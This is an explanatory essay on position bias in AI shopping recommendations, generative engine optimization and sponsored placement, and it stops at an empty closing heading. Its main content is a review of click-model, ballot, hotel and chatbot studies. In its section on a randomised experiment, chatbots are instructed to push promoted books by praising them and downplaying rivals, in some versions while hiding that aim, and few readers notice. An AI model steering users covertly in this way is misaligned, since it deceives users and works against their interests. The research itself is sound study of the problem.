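# Position bias in chatbot recommendations, generative engine optimization and the question of neutral ordering

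## What is an AI-generated list of recommendations, and who has a stake in its order?

An AI-generated list of recommendations is the answer that a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini gives when someone asks what to buy, where to eat or whom to hire. It typically names a handful of options, one below the other, with a few words about each. One option has to come first, and readers may take that position as a sign of merit. The companies behind the options have a financial stake in which one comes first.

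Suppose a user asks an assistant for a good budget laptop. The assistant lists five models, in order from A to E, with a sentence on each: A has a good screen for the money, B runs all day on one charge, and so on down to E, which is cheap and slow. Suppose also that a careful tester with nothing to sell has estimated how well each laptop would serve this buyer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Laptop | A | B | C | D | E |
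|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated quality | 80 | 79 | 78 | 70 | 60 |

The laptops are imaginary and the scores are estimates. Only a point or two separates A, B and C, so a second tester might well put B or C ahead of A, but hardly anyone would put E ahead of A. The order of the top three is therefore close to arbitrary, though the buyer can learn something from where D and E rank.

The assistant in this example is a generative engine, a system that retrieves documents and has a language model write one answer from them. Two examples are ChatGPT with search and Google's AI Mode, the conversational version of its search page. In the first step, retrieval, the engine fetches candidate documents for the question, such as reviews and shop listings, and places them in the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes. The model then writes its answer from the context and what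 it learned in training. OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists the main inputs for products: prices, descriptions and other content from outside providers, responses the model generates before it considers any new search results, and OpenAI's safety and product policies. The weight of each input depends on the request, so price counts for more when a user gives a budget of $30.

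A search engine would have returned links to shops, reviews and forums, each under a title its publisher wrote, with many more after the first page. The assistant instead returns five laptops. OpenAI tells users that not all available products will appear, and that ChatGPT may simplify product titles and descriptions and add labels such as "Budget-friendly" or "Most popular". The model generates these labels, and nobody verifies them. "Budget-friendly" might mean that reviewers often mention good value, even if the laptop isn't the cheapest. The reader therefore sees all five options described in the assistant's words, often with one marked as the best.

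L.E.K. Consulting's *Thanks to AI, Consumers Are Arriving at Brand and Retailer Sites* describes this as a verdict, in contrast to search, which leaves the sorting to the consumer. The consultancy did not measure this, but its survey of AI shoppers fits the description. Comparing options and narrowing down a shortlist made up 53% of the main uses they reported.

When the user selects laptop A from the list of laptops, ChatGPT may show a list of shops that sell it. OpenAI ranks these shops on factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the shop is the maker or primary seller. The price shown in the list of laptops is typically that of the top-ranked shop, which may not be the lowest.

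### What each party wants from the order

The user wants a suitable laptop near the top and would rather not spend an evening checking. Many users also want to avoid advertising. Zeta, which sells marketing software, surveyed 2,000 US adults who already shop with AI. According to The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping*, 58% would trust a recommendation less if they learned a brand had paid for it, and 88% would trust an assistant more if it explained why it recommended some products and excluded others. More than half worried that the assistant might leave out options that suited them better. That worry is more about the cut-off than the order, but the two are hard to separate because a product ranked sixth is left off a list of five.

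The company that runs the assistant wants users to come back, which gives it a reason to order the list well. It also needs revenue. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) says ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, and most of the commercial value of that audience lies in what it can be led to buy. Digiday's *OpenAI brings product carousels to ChatGPT ads* gives the company's reported advertising revenue target for 2026 as $2.5 billion. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail: How shoppers are adopting AI for product research ahead of Black Friday* cites an estimate by the analytics firm AdClarity that spending on ChatGPT ads was $116.6 million in October. A year at that rate would bring in about $1.4 billion, which is below the target, so OpenAI is under some pressure to sell more.

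OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* promises that ads do not influence answers, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that letting advertisers pay for rank would be "catastrophic", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. Breaking that promise would lose the company a good deal of trust if anyone found out, but it is uncertain that anyone would. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users cannot check whether someone has tilted the answers towards a product, because they have no access to the training data or the later adjustments to the model.

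Sellers' goals depend on where their products rank. The maker of B wants to overtake A, the maker of E is probably glad to be listed, and the maker of an unlisted laptop F wants to get in. The Business Times' *Who picked this gift?* links retailers' growing investment in this area to the short answers shoppers now get in place of endless links. Sellers can get in by buying an ad or through generative engine optimization (GEO), which means changing content so that a generative engine mentions, cites or recommends it more often or more prominently. For instance, a seller might place praise for a product on other companies' websites. In a Wall Street Journal column that Mint republished, Christopher Mims describes a growing number of small and midsize businesses that pay heavily for GEO.

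The value of such a place to a seller is hard to estimate. Evan Bailyn, who runs a GEO agency, told Mims that on average 44% of his clients' referrals now come from AI. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, an analysis of 973 online shops up to August 2025, puts visits from ChatGPT's links at less than 0.2% of all traffic. Google's unpaid results brought about 200 times as many. The first figure is a share of referrals and the second a share of all traffic, and Bailyn's clients mostly make specialised goods, but he also has a commercial interest in a high figure because he sells GEO services. L.E.K. still put AI referrals below 0.5% of traffic in 2026, after two years of growth at 176% a year. These counts all miss buyers who read a recommendation in ChatGPT and then look the product up on Amazon, so the low figures are lower bounds, probably well below the true ones.

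### Organic and sponsored places

A place in the list is sponsored if somebody paid the platform for it and organic otherwise. So far, ChatGPT has shown ads separately, below the answer and under a "sponsored" label. One of two versions of OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* also states that OpenAI's partnerships do not influence product results. The other version lacks that sentence, and neither has a date to show which came first.

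Google is mixing ads and recommendations more closely. It says AI Mode's organic recommendations are based on relevance to the query, and it has been testing a separate, labelled format for retailers that stock the recommended products. According to eCommerceNews, Google is also testing Highlighted Answers, a format in which an ad can appear in the list of recommendations itself if Google judges it highly relevant and good enough. PPC Land's *Google's new AI search ad formats reshape how brands reach buyers* points out that only the word "Sponsored" then distinguishes the ad's position from an organic one. In the laptop example, a sponsored sixth model could appear between B and C.

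A recommendation's place in the list can be organic even when someone paid to influence it. If the maker of B pays an agency to spread favourable text across the web, and B rises to first place as a result, that place is still organic. The platform received no payment, and the user sees no label.

### Readers' bias and the model's bias

Researchers use "position bias" for two things that need separate names. Position bias proper is readers' tendency to favour an option because of its place in a list, beyond what its merit explains. If most readers choose laptop A when it comes first, that is little evidence of position bias, since A may be the best of the five. But if many more readers choose B when the same list is shown with B on top, merit can't explain the difference.

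Input-order bias is a language model's tendency to favour an option because of where it appears in the text the model receives. Suppose that text contains one review of each laptop. If the model recommends C when C's review comes first, but would recommend A if A's review came first, it has an input-order bias. This bias can also give C a better position in the answer, where readers' own position bias adds to its advantage.

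### How many people ask an assistant what to buy

Estimates of how many people research purchases with AI vary widely, and most come from firms with something to sell. In a survey from April 2026, L.E.K., which advises retailers, found that about 30% of 19,122 US consumers had used AI tools in the past three months to research, compare or decide on purchases. In another survey from the same month, the coupon site CouponFollow found that 81% of 1,007 US consumers had used AI to research a purchase, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI is becoming America's new shopping sidekick*. CouponFollow's figure has no three-month limit, which explains some of the gap. Its sample may explain more, since respondents answered online and millennials were the largest group. But L.E.K. found only 42% even among millennials, so its survey looks like the better guide to current habits.

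Pollsters with no shopping business to promote have less data on this question. In a July 2025 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, about one-quarter of US adults said they use AI to shop, according to WTOP News' *How US adults are using AI, according to AP-NORC polling* (2025). The poll is now rather old, but it drew on a probability-based panel, according to AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption*, which makes it sounder than most of the commercial surveys. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) is based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. Of these, 49% use chatbots, 42% use them to search for information, and 60% read the AI summaries above search results. The center's main funder is the Pew Charitable Trusts. Pew Research Center's published list of chatbot uses does not include shopping.

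In the 2026 holiday season, the National Retail Federation, the retailers' trade body, found with the research firm Prosper Insights & Analytics that 59% of holiday shoppers planned to use AI over the Thanksgiving weekend (NDTV Profit's *Cyber Monday*). Afterwards, 53% of the weekend's shoppers said they had used it, according to MHL News' *219 Million Consumers Shopped Over Thanksgiving Weekend*. Those uses include keeping track of gift lists and searching by image. Only a quarter of the AI users mentioned product recommendations, or about 13% of all the weekend's shoppers.

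The marketing agency Brainlabs also put the share of US and UK shoppers who use AI for product research at 13%, up from 6% a year earlier, in figures Digiday published. Samsung Ads, which sells television advertising, found in November that three in ten US gift buyers had already used an assistant for holiday shopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Shoppers Let AI Shop But Want The Final Say, Data Shows*. Gartner, which sells research to companies, asked about willingness rather than use and found that 34% of 1,004 US consumers were very or extremely willing to use AI for gift recommendations, as IT-Online's *Consumers more willing to use GenAI for gift recommendations* (2026) reports. It seems fair to conclude that between an eighth and a third of US shoppers use AI for shopping, and that the share is rising.

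In July 2026 Semrush, which sells tools for search and AI visibility, found that 57.5% of US adults who use AI at least occasionally had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. Tannenbaum (2026), whose company helps brands become more visible in AI answers, warns in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* against reading this as the share of conversations that end in a purchase. If each conversation has the same independent chance *q* of leading to a purchase, the chance of at least one purchase in *m* conversations is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*. If *q* is 2%, a person who has 42 conversations has a 57% chance of buying something at least once.

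Most people also check before they pay. Modern Retail's *AI boosts discovery but reviews still seal the deal, new research shows* reports that only 5% of respondents to a survey by Feedvisor, which sells software to online merchants, said they buy an assistant's recommendation on the spot. L.E.K. found that 94% of AI shoppers check what the assistant tells them. Checking limits the harm from a bad first pick, but it helps laptop F less, because the shopper never hears of it and so doesn't look it up.

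Shopping is a small part of what people do with chatbots. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* cites a 2025 estimate by Chatterji and colleagues that 2.1% of ChatGPT conversations involve products people can buy. If each of its 1.2 billion weekly users had only one conversation a week, that would still be about 25 million conversations.

### Why the order becomes a problem

Suppose a million people ask and the assistant sorts the five laptops by estimated quality. A comes first every time, although it scored only one point higher than B and the tester could barely tell them apart. An ordering rule is any procedure that turns a set of options into a list, whether it sorts, judges or draws lots. Every such rule distributes exposure, the share of readers' attention that an option receives because of its position. Sorting by estimated quality gives A all the exposure of first place.

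The maker of B now has a strong reason to gain two more points. It can build a better laptop, or it can work on the reviews and web pages that the assistant uses to estimate quality. The second option is often cheaper and quicker. If it succeeds, B moves to the top even though the laptop hasn't changed, and the maker of A has a reason to do the same.

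## Why does first place carry an advantage, and is following the order a mistake?

Buyers don't read about all five laptops with equal care, so the makers of laptops A and B have reason to fight over first place. Researchers have four main explanations for why the top option does better than its merit warrants.

One reason first place carries an advantage is attention, since people start reading at the top and some never reach the bottom. Another is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough. A buyer who reads that A has a good screen for the money may stop there, without forming an opinion about B. A third reason is trust in the ranker. A buyer may read about both, slightly prefer B, and still pick A because they trust the assistant's ranking more than their own judgment. Buyers may also use position to infer qualities they can't check. Nobody can tell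 from one sentence whether a hinge will break after a year, but if the first item on past lists usually turned out well, a buyer has some reason to expect the same of A. This inference can apply to lists in general, while trust applies to a particular ranker, though the two often occur together.

### How looking and liking combine

The simplest formal account is the position-based click model, which de Leon-Martinez, Kveton and Moro (2026), in *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces*, write as a product of two probabilities:

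P(click) = P(the reader looks at the position) × P(the item attracts a reader who looks at it)

Whether a reader looks at an item depends only on its position, and whether they click after looking depends only on the item. Suppose A and B are equally attractive, so half of the people who look at either one click on it, and that 90% of readers look at first place and 60% at second. Out of 1,000 readers, A gets 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 450 clicks in first place, and B gets 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 300 in second. If they swap places, B gets 450 clicks and A gets 300.

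Anyone who counted clicks without swapping the laptops would conclude that A is 1.5 times as popular as B. The swap reveals the distortion, because the same laptop gets 1.5 times as many clicks in first place as in second. But it can't show whether 90% of people look at the first place and 60% at the second or, say, 60% and 40%, so researchers need eye tracking to measure those rates.

The cascade model instead assumes that readers satisfice. They always look at the first item and move on only if it doesn't appeal to them. A then gets 500 clicks and B gets 250. If A improves enough to attract 80% of readers, B's clicks fall to 100. In the position-based model, B would keep its 300, because a better A doesn't change how many people look at second place.

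Neither model accounts for a reader who looks at both laptops and picks A out of deference to the list. When researchers fit the position-based model to such a reader's clicks, it counts the effect of deference as extra looking at A. De Leon-Martinez and colleagues found a related problem with film menus, where models that predicted clicks well could still be wrong about where people looked.

### Search results in the wrong order

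Eye tracking supports the attention explanation. In *Riding the Carousel*, De Leon-Martinez, Kveton and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 87 people choosing films from a page modelled on Netflix. The participants' first glances clustered at the top left, and from most rows their eyes were about twice as likely to move down as up. The researchers had shuffled the genres between rows, so better genres at the top can't explain the pattern.

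Attention doesn't explain everything, though. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005), 34 Cornell students answered ten questions using Google. They looked at the first two results almost equally often, but clicked the first far more. Google's first result may simply have been better. So in a second round, the researchers assigned 22 students to one of three versions of the results page: Google's own order, the same order with the top two results swapped, or the whole list reversed. None of the students suspected tampering. Separate judges rated how promising each result looked from its title and snippet.

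The table gives the number of times students clicked only the first result shown and only the second.

| Result the judges preferred | Google's order: first / second | Swapped order: first / second |
|---|---|---|
| The one shown first | 19 / 1 | 15 / 1 |
| Neither | 9 / 1 | 11 / 3 |
| The one shown second | 5 / 2 | 10 / 7 |

The middle row is the closest match to two equally attractive laptops, and first place won there by 20 clicks to 4. In the bottom row, students clicked more often on the result that the judges thought was worse. The difference between the top and bottom rows is statistically significant in both groups (p = 0.003). However, all these clicks came from fewer than 22 students, and the test treats each click as independent, so I would put more weight on the direction of the difference than on its exact size.

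The 2005 paper attributes the pattern to trust in Google. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), a fuller account, offers trust only as a conjecture. That caution seems right, because a habit of clicking the top link would produce the same clicks. The students also responded to quality. When the list was reversed, the average position of the results they clicked moved down from 2.66 to 4.03.

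*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) also found that college students were strongly drawn to higher links, even when the snippets were less relevant. When the researchers made the results worse, the students examined them more closely but still succeeded less often. All five people who wrote the 2005 paper also worked on this one, so it isn't an independent replication.

Other researchers also lean towards trust as the explanation. Glick et al. conclude that people click high-ranked results partly because their attention is limited, but mainly because they rely on the search engine's reputation in place of each website's. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) accepts that people click these results partly to save mental effort, and suggests that they may also read a high rank as a sign of expertise.

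### Shuffled hotels, ballots and papers

Clicking on a search result takes a few seconds, so clicks may be a poor guide to choices that cost money. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 hotel searches on the booking site Expedia. In about a third of them, Expedia had listed the hotels in random order. A hotel in the top five places was still about six percentage points more likely to get a click than a similar one below twentieth place. The average hotel in the sample got a click about 4% of the time. Hotels listed higher sold more because more people clicked on them, but once visitors had clicked on a hotel, its position made no detectable difference to whether they booked it.

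Under Expedia's normal ranking, hotels nearer the top were also more likely to be booked once clicked, presumably because Expedia places hotels that suit people higher. A study of that ranking alone would have overestimated the effect of position by including some of the effect of the hotels' merit.

Ursu also tried to separate effort from expectation. Expedia often placed an advertisement for an unnamed discount hotel in fifth position, which pushed the fifth hotel down to sixth. That hotel's implied merit hadn't changed, since it was still the fifth hotel listed, but its click rate was about two percentage points lower. Ursu concludes that position works through the effort of searching and puts the average cost of moving down one place at $2.64, or $1.92 in the journal version of *The Power of Rankings*. The test isn't conclusive, because visitors may judge a hotel by its place on the screen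 without counting hotels, and the data don't record clicks on the advertisement. Expedia also released only searches with at least one click, so the data leave out people who gave up before clicking.

Voters can't click on a candidate to learn more, but some ballots show each candidate's party. In California, officials draw the letters of the alphabet at random to set the order of candidates, then rotate that order through the state's 80 assembly districts. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) uses this procedure to study 473 candidates in 80 statewide races between 1978 and 2002. In general elections, being listed first changed Democrats' vote share by 0.05 percentage points and Republicans' by −0.06, neither distinguishable from zero. In primaries, where all the candidates share a party, it added about two points for candidates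 of either party. In races for the one nonpartisan office, it added about two points in general elections and more than three in primaries. First place might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of the primaries.

These results suggest that position matters most when voters have little other information. A buyer who already knows laptop B's brand may similarly be little influenced by order, though ballot results can't establish that.

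Ho and Imai also show that a single random ordering can produce a misleading estimate. Earlier researchers had estimated that being listed first rather than last gained George W. Bush more than nine points in California in 2000. But the state draws only one order per election, and the districts where Bush was listed first happened to have more registered Republicans. Comparing first place with all other positions cut the estimate to about one point, which was no longer statistically significant. But Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, examined over 29,000 Californian local elections with random ballot order and again found that candidates listed first get more votes.

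Experts also seem to favour whatever is listed first. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, emails a weekly list of new economics papers in effectively random order. The list has more than 23,000 subscribers, according to the Stockholm School of Economics. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues found in *It's Good to Be First* that readers were about 30% more likely to view and download the paper listed first, and other researchers were about 30% more likely to cite it later. Feenberg and colleagues suggest that busy readers skim the first few titles, but their 2015 working paper reports that the last paper on the list also gained, which skimming from the top wouldn't predict.

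Novarese and Wilson (2013), in *Being in the Right Place*, shuffled some of the lists in another email service for economists and counted downloads. The last paper got more downloads than the one just above it. This can't be fully explained by readers tiring on the way down or expecting quality to fall with rank, since in either case downloads should never rise towards the bottom. When the order was random, first place kept its advantage in long lists but lost it in short ones. The short-list result may not apply to a list of five laptops, because most buyers want only one laptop, while an economist can download as many papers as she likes.

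First place doesn't always get the most clicks. *The Impact of Position and Contrast Effects in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a randomised field experiment in online shopping in which relevant products got more clicks in second and third place than in first. They also got more clicks when irrelevant products surrounded them, although the set as a whole got fewer. A product may stand out more with something worse above it, but that is a guess. The result at least suggests that an advantage for first place in one kind of list should be tested before it is assumed in another.

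### When is following the order a mistake?

A reader who favours the top option may be acting sensibly, even though the word "bias" suggests an error. The five laptops in the earlier example score 80, 79, 78, 70 and 60. If the assistant sorts them by a careful tester's estimates, a buyer who takes the first without reading further gets the 80 and saves time. If the order is random, that buyer gets 73.4 on average. If the maker of E, the lowest-scoring laptop, has bought first place, the buyer gets 60. The buyer may be unable to tell these three cases apart.

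Taking the first laptop can be reasonable even when the order is random. A buyer who would gladly give up ten points of quality to avoid half an hour's reading is better off accepting an expected loss of 6.6 points. But it would be a mistake to believe that the first laptop is better because it is first. A paid order can also carry some information, if makers of better laptops can afford to pay more, but readers have to know about the payment to discount the order properly.

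Deference is harder to judge when readers have formed a view of their own. Suppose the ranker picks the better of two options with probability *r* and the reader does so with probability *s*. If their errors are independent and neither option is better in advance, then when they disagree the ranker is right with probability

*r*(1 − *s*) / [*r*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *r*)*s*]

This exceeds one half exactly when *r* is greater than *s*. Readers should therefore defer to a ranker that is more reliable than they are, and otherwise follow their own judgment.

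In Joachims and colleagues' study, the judges saw a difference between Google's top two results on 120 pages across the normal and swapped groups, and on 72 of them (60%) they preferred the one Google had ranked first. Two judges who both had a preference agreed 82.5% of the time. If a student could read snippets with 80% accuracy by the judges' standard, Google would be right in only about 27% of the cases where it and the student disagreed. By this rough estimate, the students gave the order too much weight. The estimate favors the students' reading, since they were probably quicker and less careful than the judges, and Google may have used information about the pages that the snippets didn't show.

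People can also keep using a rule of thumb after the conditions that made it work have changed. Belloni, Fang and Pekeč (2025) studied judicial elections in North Carolina, where the ballot showed candidates' parties in some races but not others. Partisan voters can use the order of parties in the labelled races to guess the candidates' parties in the unlabelled ones. When the two orders differ, that guess can lead them to vote for the other party's candidate.

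Choices that are reasonable for each reader can add up to a bad result. In Ho and Imai's model, voters stop reading when the effort of considering another candidate outweighs the benefit, which is small because one vote is very unlikely to decide the race. Together they may elect whoever the lottery put first without any of them making a mistake. Likewise, when a million buyers choose A over B, each gains a point of estimated quality and saves some time, but the maker of B loses nearly all its sales.

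### What must researchers vary to tell the explanations apart?

Shuffling the order separates position from merit, but it can't show why position matters. Each explanation calls for a further change.

| Explanation | What to change or record | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Record where readers look | The advantage vanishes among readers who looked at every option |
| Satisficing | Make only the first option worse | More readers go on to later options |
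| Trust in the ranker | Put another ranker's name on the same list | The advantage changes with the name |
| Inference from position | Tell some readers that the order is random | The advantage shrinks among those readers |

Telling readers that the order is random should weaken trust along with inference, so it mainly separates both of them from effort. Expedia's visitors didn't know about the shuffle and could have gone on believing that the top hotels were the best. Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024), in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, show why clicks alone can't settle the matter. In their model, a shopper gives each product a priority *z* and opens the one with the highest *z* next:

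*z* = *a* + *μ* + *σζ*(*c*/*σ*)

Here *a* is the quality visible in the list, *μ* is the hidden quality the shopper expects to find, *σ* is how much hidden quality varies, *c* is the effort of looking, and *ζ* is a function that falls as effort rises. A product lower down may have a smaller *z* because the shopper expects less of it or because reaching it takes more work. Either way, the shopper is less likely to open it.

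Fong and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment to separate the effects of effort and beliefs. Participants repeatedly searched for a product with one visible and one hidden attribute. One group saw a random order and knew it was random, so any advantage for the top position had to come from effort. A second group saw a random order without being told it was random, and a third saw an order that tended to put better products first. Both effort and beliefs contributed to the top position's advantage. Participants who saw the informative order also relied on it more as they learned that it worked.

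In a second experiment, the researchers secretly replaced the informative order partway through. Some participants then got a random order and kept favouring the top for several rounds. Others got an order with the worst products in the top two places, as a platform might arrange if those products earned it more. A model that attributed the whole advantage of position to effort predicted that this switch would reduce consumers' surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, by 3.3%. A model that let consumers learn predicted a loss of 0.84%.

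The smaller figure depends on practice, because these participants repeated the task many times and saw the hidden attribute of every product they opened. Someone who buys a laptop every five years gets far less feedback, so a mistaken belief about the list could last much longer.

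## How strongly do people favour the first options in a chatbot's answer?

Ballots, search results and film menus mostly leave people to judge the options for themselves, whereas a chatbot that lists five laptops does more of the judging for them. Reading about all five takes seconds, so the effort of looking should matter less than it does among hundreds of hotels. But the assistant has also chosen the five, written a reason to buy each one and perhaps marked the first as the best. The first laptop therefore tends to come with a favourable description and the assistant's endorsement, meaning any sign that the assistant considers an option the best choice. A buyer who chooses that laptop may be influenced by its position, its description, the endorsement or its quality.

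### Shoppers in Google's AI Mode

*The Funnel's New Gatekeeper*, a report by the marketing firm Citation Labs, includes a figure for how strongly people favour the first option. It covers 48 Americans who thought aloud while shopping. They completed 185 tasks, 149 in AI Mode and 36 in ordinary Google Search. They looked for a television and soundbar, a washer and dryer for under $2,000, cheaper car insurance for a family with a teenage driver, and a laptop for a small business.

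The participant's top pick was the item Google listed first in 74% of the 137 AI Mode tasks with a recorded rank, and an item listed third or lower in about 10%. In 64% of all AI Mode tasks, the participant read the answer and named finalists without clicking anything. The share of tasks without a click ranged from 47% for washers and dryers, which have to fit a particular space, to 85% for insurance.

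The analysts counted an item as first if it topped its section of the AI Mode answer, wherever that section stood on the page. An answer can have several sections, each typically with two to five items. An answer with three sections has three first places, and a reader may have passed several other products before reaching the last one. Someone choosing at random within a section would pick the top item between 20% and 50% of the time. The 74% figure is well above that, but it doesn't measure how strongly people favour the very first product in the answer.

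It also doesn't separate the effect of a product's position from the effect of its merit. Google presumably tries to put suitable products on top, and nobody swapped their order the way Joachims and colleagues did with search results.

The AI's description of each option may also have influenced people's choices. The analysts coded the reasons for each choice and found that the AI's wording was a factor in 37% of AI Mode tasks and a familiar brand in 34%. For insurance, where people had fewer favourites, the wording was a factor in 59%. One participant leaned towards Travelers and USAA because the answer gave their prices in dollars but gave only percentages for State Farm and Geico. Participants who passed over the top item usually chose a brand they knew.

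The instructions probably inflated the figure too. Participants had to shortlist two or three options, mostly for an imaginary friend, and spent no money. Someone who just read out the top two items of a section, in order, would look the same as someone who preferred the first. The result might differ for people buying one laptop with their own money.

Citation Labs' comparison gives little support to its suggestion that first place in an AI Mode list may be worth more than first place in search ever was. For laptops and insurance, participants passed over a higher-ranked item in 26% of AI Mode tasks and 29% of Search tasks, which is not a meaningful difference. But the study included only 36 Search tasks, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

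Published accounts of the study also differ on the average rank of the top pick. *How consumers navigate high-stakes purchases in AI Mode* (Indig, 2026) gives 1.35, Citation Labs' *Google AI Mode Changes Buyer Shortlisting* gives 1.54, and the full report contains both numbers. If 74% of picks stood first, 16% second and 10% third or lower, an average of 1.35 means that practically all of the last group stood third. An average of 1.54 means that the last group averaged close to fifth, which is hard to reconcile with sections of two to five items. So 1.35 is probably right, but with either number, people chose the first option far more often than any other.

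The share of shortlists that people took straight from the AI's answer is less clear, because the study's figures conflict. The headline figure is 74%, but nothing in the raw counts produces it. The full report also gives 88% for all 149 AI Mode tasks, but a table gives the same 88% for just 56 laptop and insurance tasks. A note under the table gives 69% for AI Mode across the full study, based on 181 tasks, although AI Mode had only 149. The raw counts are 117 out of 147, or 80%. The 69% seems to include the ordinary Search tasks by mistake, since adding them to the counts produces almost exactly that figure.

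These mistakes don't change the general pattern, but they suggest that the figures got little checking. Citation Labs also has a commercial interest in a large effect, because it sells help with visibility in AI answers, and the report promotes the company's tracking tool.

### Patients who opened several businesses

Another marketing firm, Sagapixel, reached the opposite conclusion after watching 52 people in the United States and Canada use AI Mode to look for a dentist, a Botox provider and a dermatologist to check a mole (Olivo, *Google AI Mode Sends Traffic in 69% of Transactional Queries*). Over 141 searches, participants opened 3.7 results on average, 89% clicked on more than one business, and 84% scrolled beyond the first screen. Only 27% felt ready to decide from what AI Mode told them, and 69% of sessions included a visit to a website.

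Olivo concludes that businesses should aim for a place among the top few and stop worrying about being first. That goes further than the evidence, because the study counted how many businesses people opened, but the report doesn't give the list position of the one they chose. People may have opened several and still favoured the first.

Each result suits the firm that published it. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode sends traffic on 69% of transactional queries* describes Sagapixel as a marketing firm for healthcare providers, whose websites would lose value if patients stopped visiting them. But the tasks differ enough to explain much of the disagreement, since people probably check more when they have more to lose. Sagapixel asked people to act as though they personally needed the service, and anyone choosing a doctor to examine a worrying mole has good reason to check. An earlier AI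 Mode study by Growth Memo, with 250 tasks, found a median of zero clicks to outside sites.

### Books promoted at random

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomised which products came first in two preregistered experiments with 2,012 US adults who regularly read eBooks. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and chose one to receive afterwards.

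The software secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". This meant only that the system would promote them; no publisher had paid. Because the choice was random, the sponsored books were on average as good as the others, so people who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

Participants used one of five versions of the shop. In the search version, each page held ten results, and two sponsored books appeared at the top. In the four chat versions, participants talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which searched the catalogue for them. Each search returned the five closest matches, including one sponsored book. That book appeared first in a carousel, a row of items to swipe through.

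| Version | Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Top of each page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | First in the carousel, neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | As above, but the model argues for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, open persuasion | As above, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
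| Chat, hidden persuasion | The model argues for them but conceals its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The placement-only chat comes closest to a test of position alone. Readers chose the first option 26.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 22.5% to 31.2%), compared with the 20% expected by chance. If the remaining choices were split equally among the other four places, then out of 100 laptop buyers who behaved like these readers, about 27 would choose the top laptop and about 18 would choose each of the others, whichever laptop was on top.

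That advantage is real but far below 74%. The two figures come from different products and tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure any single effect. Merit probably explains a good part of it, since Google had reasons for ranking some televisions above others, while Salvi and colleagues put a randomly chosen match first. Wording and familiar brands could explain more of it.

The experiment can't show whether position bias is stronger in a chat than in a search. In the search version, 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book, which is indistinguishable from chance. But the difference between the two versions was only 4.4 percentage points and not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect differences of about ten points, so they could easily have missed a difference of four.

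### What the model's arguments added

Persuasion had a much larger effect. When the model was told to argue for the sponsored book as well as place it first, the share of participants who chose a sponsored book rose by 34.4 percentage points, to 61.2%. This effect did not differ significantly among the five models.

The models praised sponsored books highly, linked them to the reader's tastes and gave each one about 67 more words. They also attached caveats to the competing books or described them flatly. In the laptop list, the equivalent would be an enthusiastic paragraph about A and a remark that B "may feel a little basic". The models rarely made outright false claims.

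Downplaying the alternatives may have influenced participants more than praising the sponsored book. Participants were more likely to choose the sponsored book when the model hedged about the alternatives or undersold them, while the amount of glowing language made no detectable difference. But almost every sponsored book received that language, so there was little variation to study. The models also adapted their tactics to each conversation, so a participant who was already leaning towards the sponsored book might have prompted more caveats about the others.

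Telling participants about the promotion barely reduced its effect. In one version, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label then appeared beside each of them, but 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. That was 5.7 points lower than in the unlabelled version. The difference was not statistically significant, and the reported standard errors are compatible with anything from no drop to one of about 12 points. The two versions were also separate experiments, with the unlabelled one run in January and the labelled one in February. The label didn't come close to cancelling the persuasion, though it may have weakened it. The experiment also didn't test a label on a book that was merely listed first, which is the relevant case for an ordinary ad between laptops B and C.

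Few participants noticed the steering. The accuracy figures in the table show what share of the books a participant named as promoted really were, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero. In the persuasion version, only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias, although those who did were correct about 80% of the time. Hardly anyone noticed it in the placement-only chat, probably because a single book at the front of a row looks like any other recommendation. The 35.1% figure for the labelled version is more surprising, because the labels showed which books were promoted. Salvi and colleagues think people saw the label but didn't connect it to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have felt that an openly labelled promotion doesn't count as bias.

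After choosing, participants could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no reliable difference between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion had created genuine conviction, but the evidence is weak, because most people in every version preferred the dollar even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Participants may not have cared much which book they picked, and people who don't care much are probably easier to steer. When the researchers revealed which books the system had promoted, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion versions and by 3.2 in the placement-only chat.

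### From a carousel of books to a list of laptops

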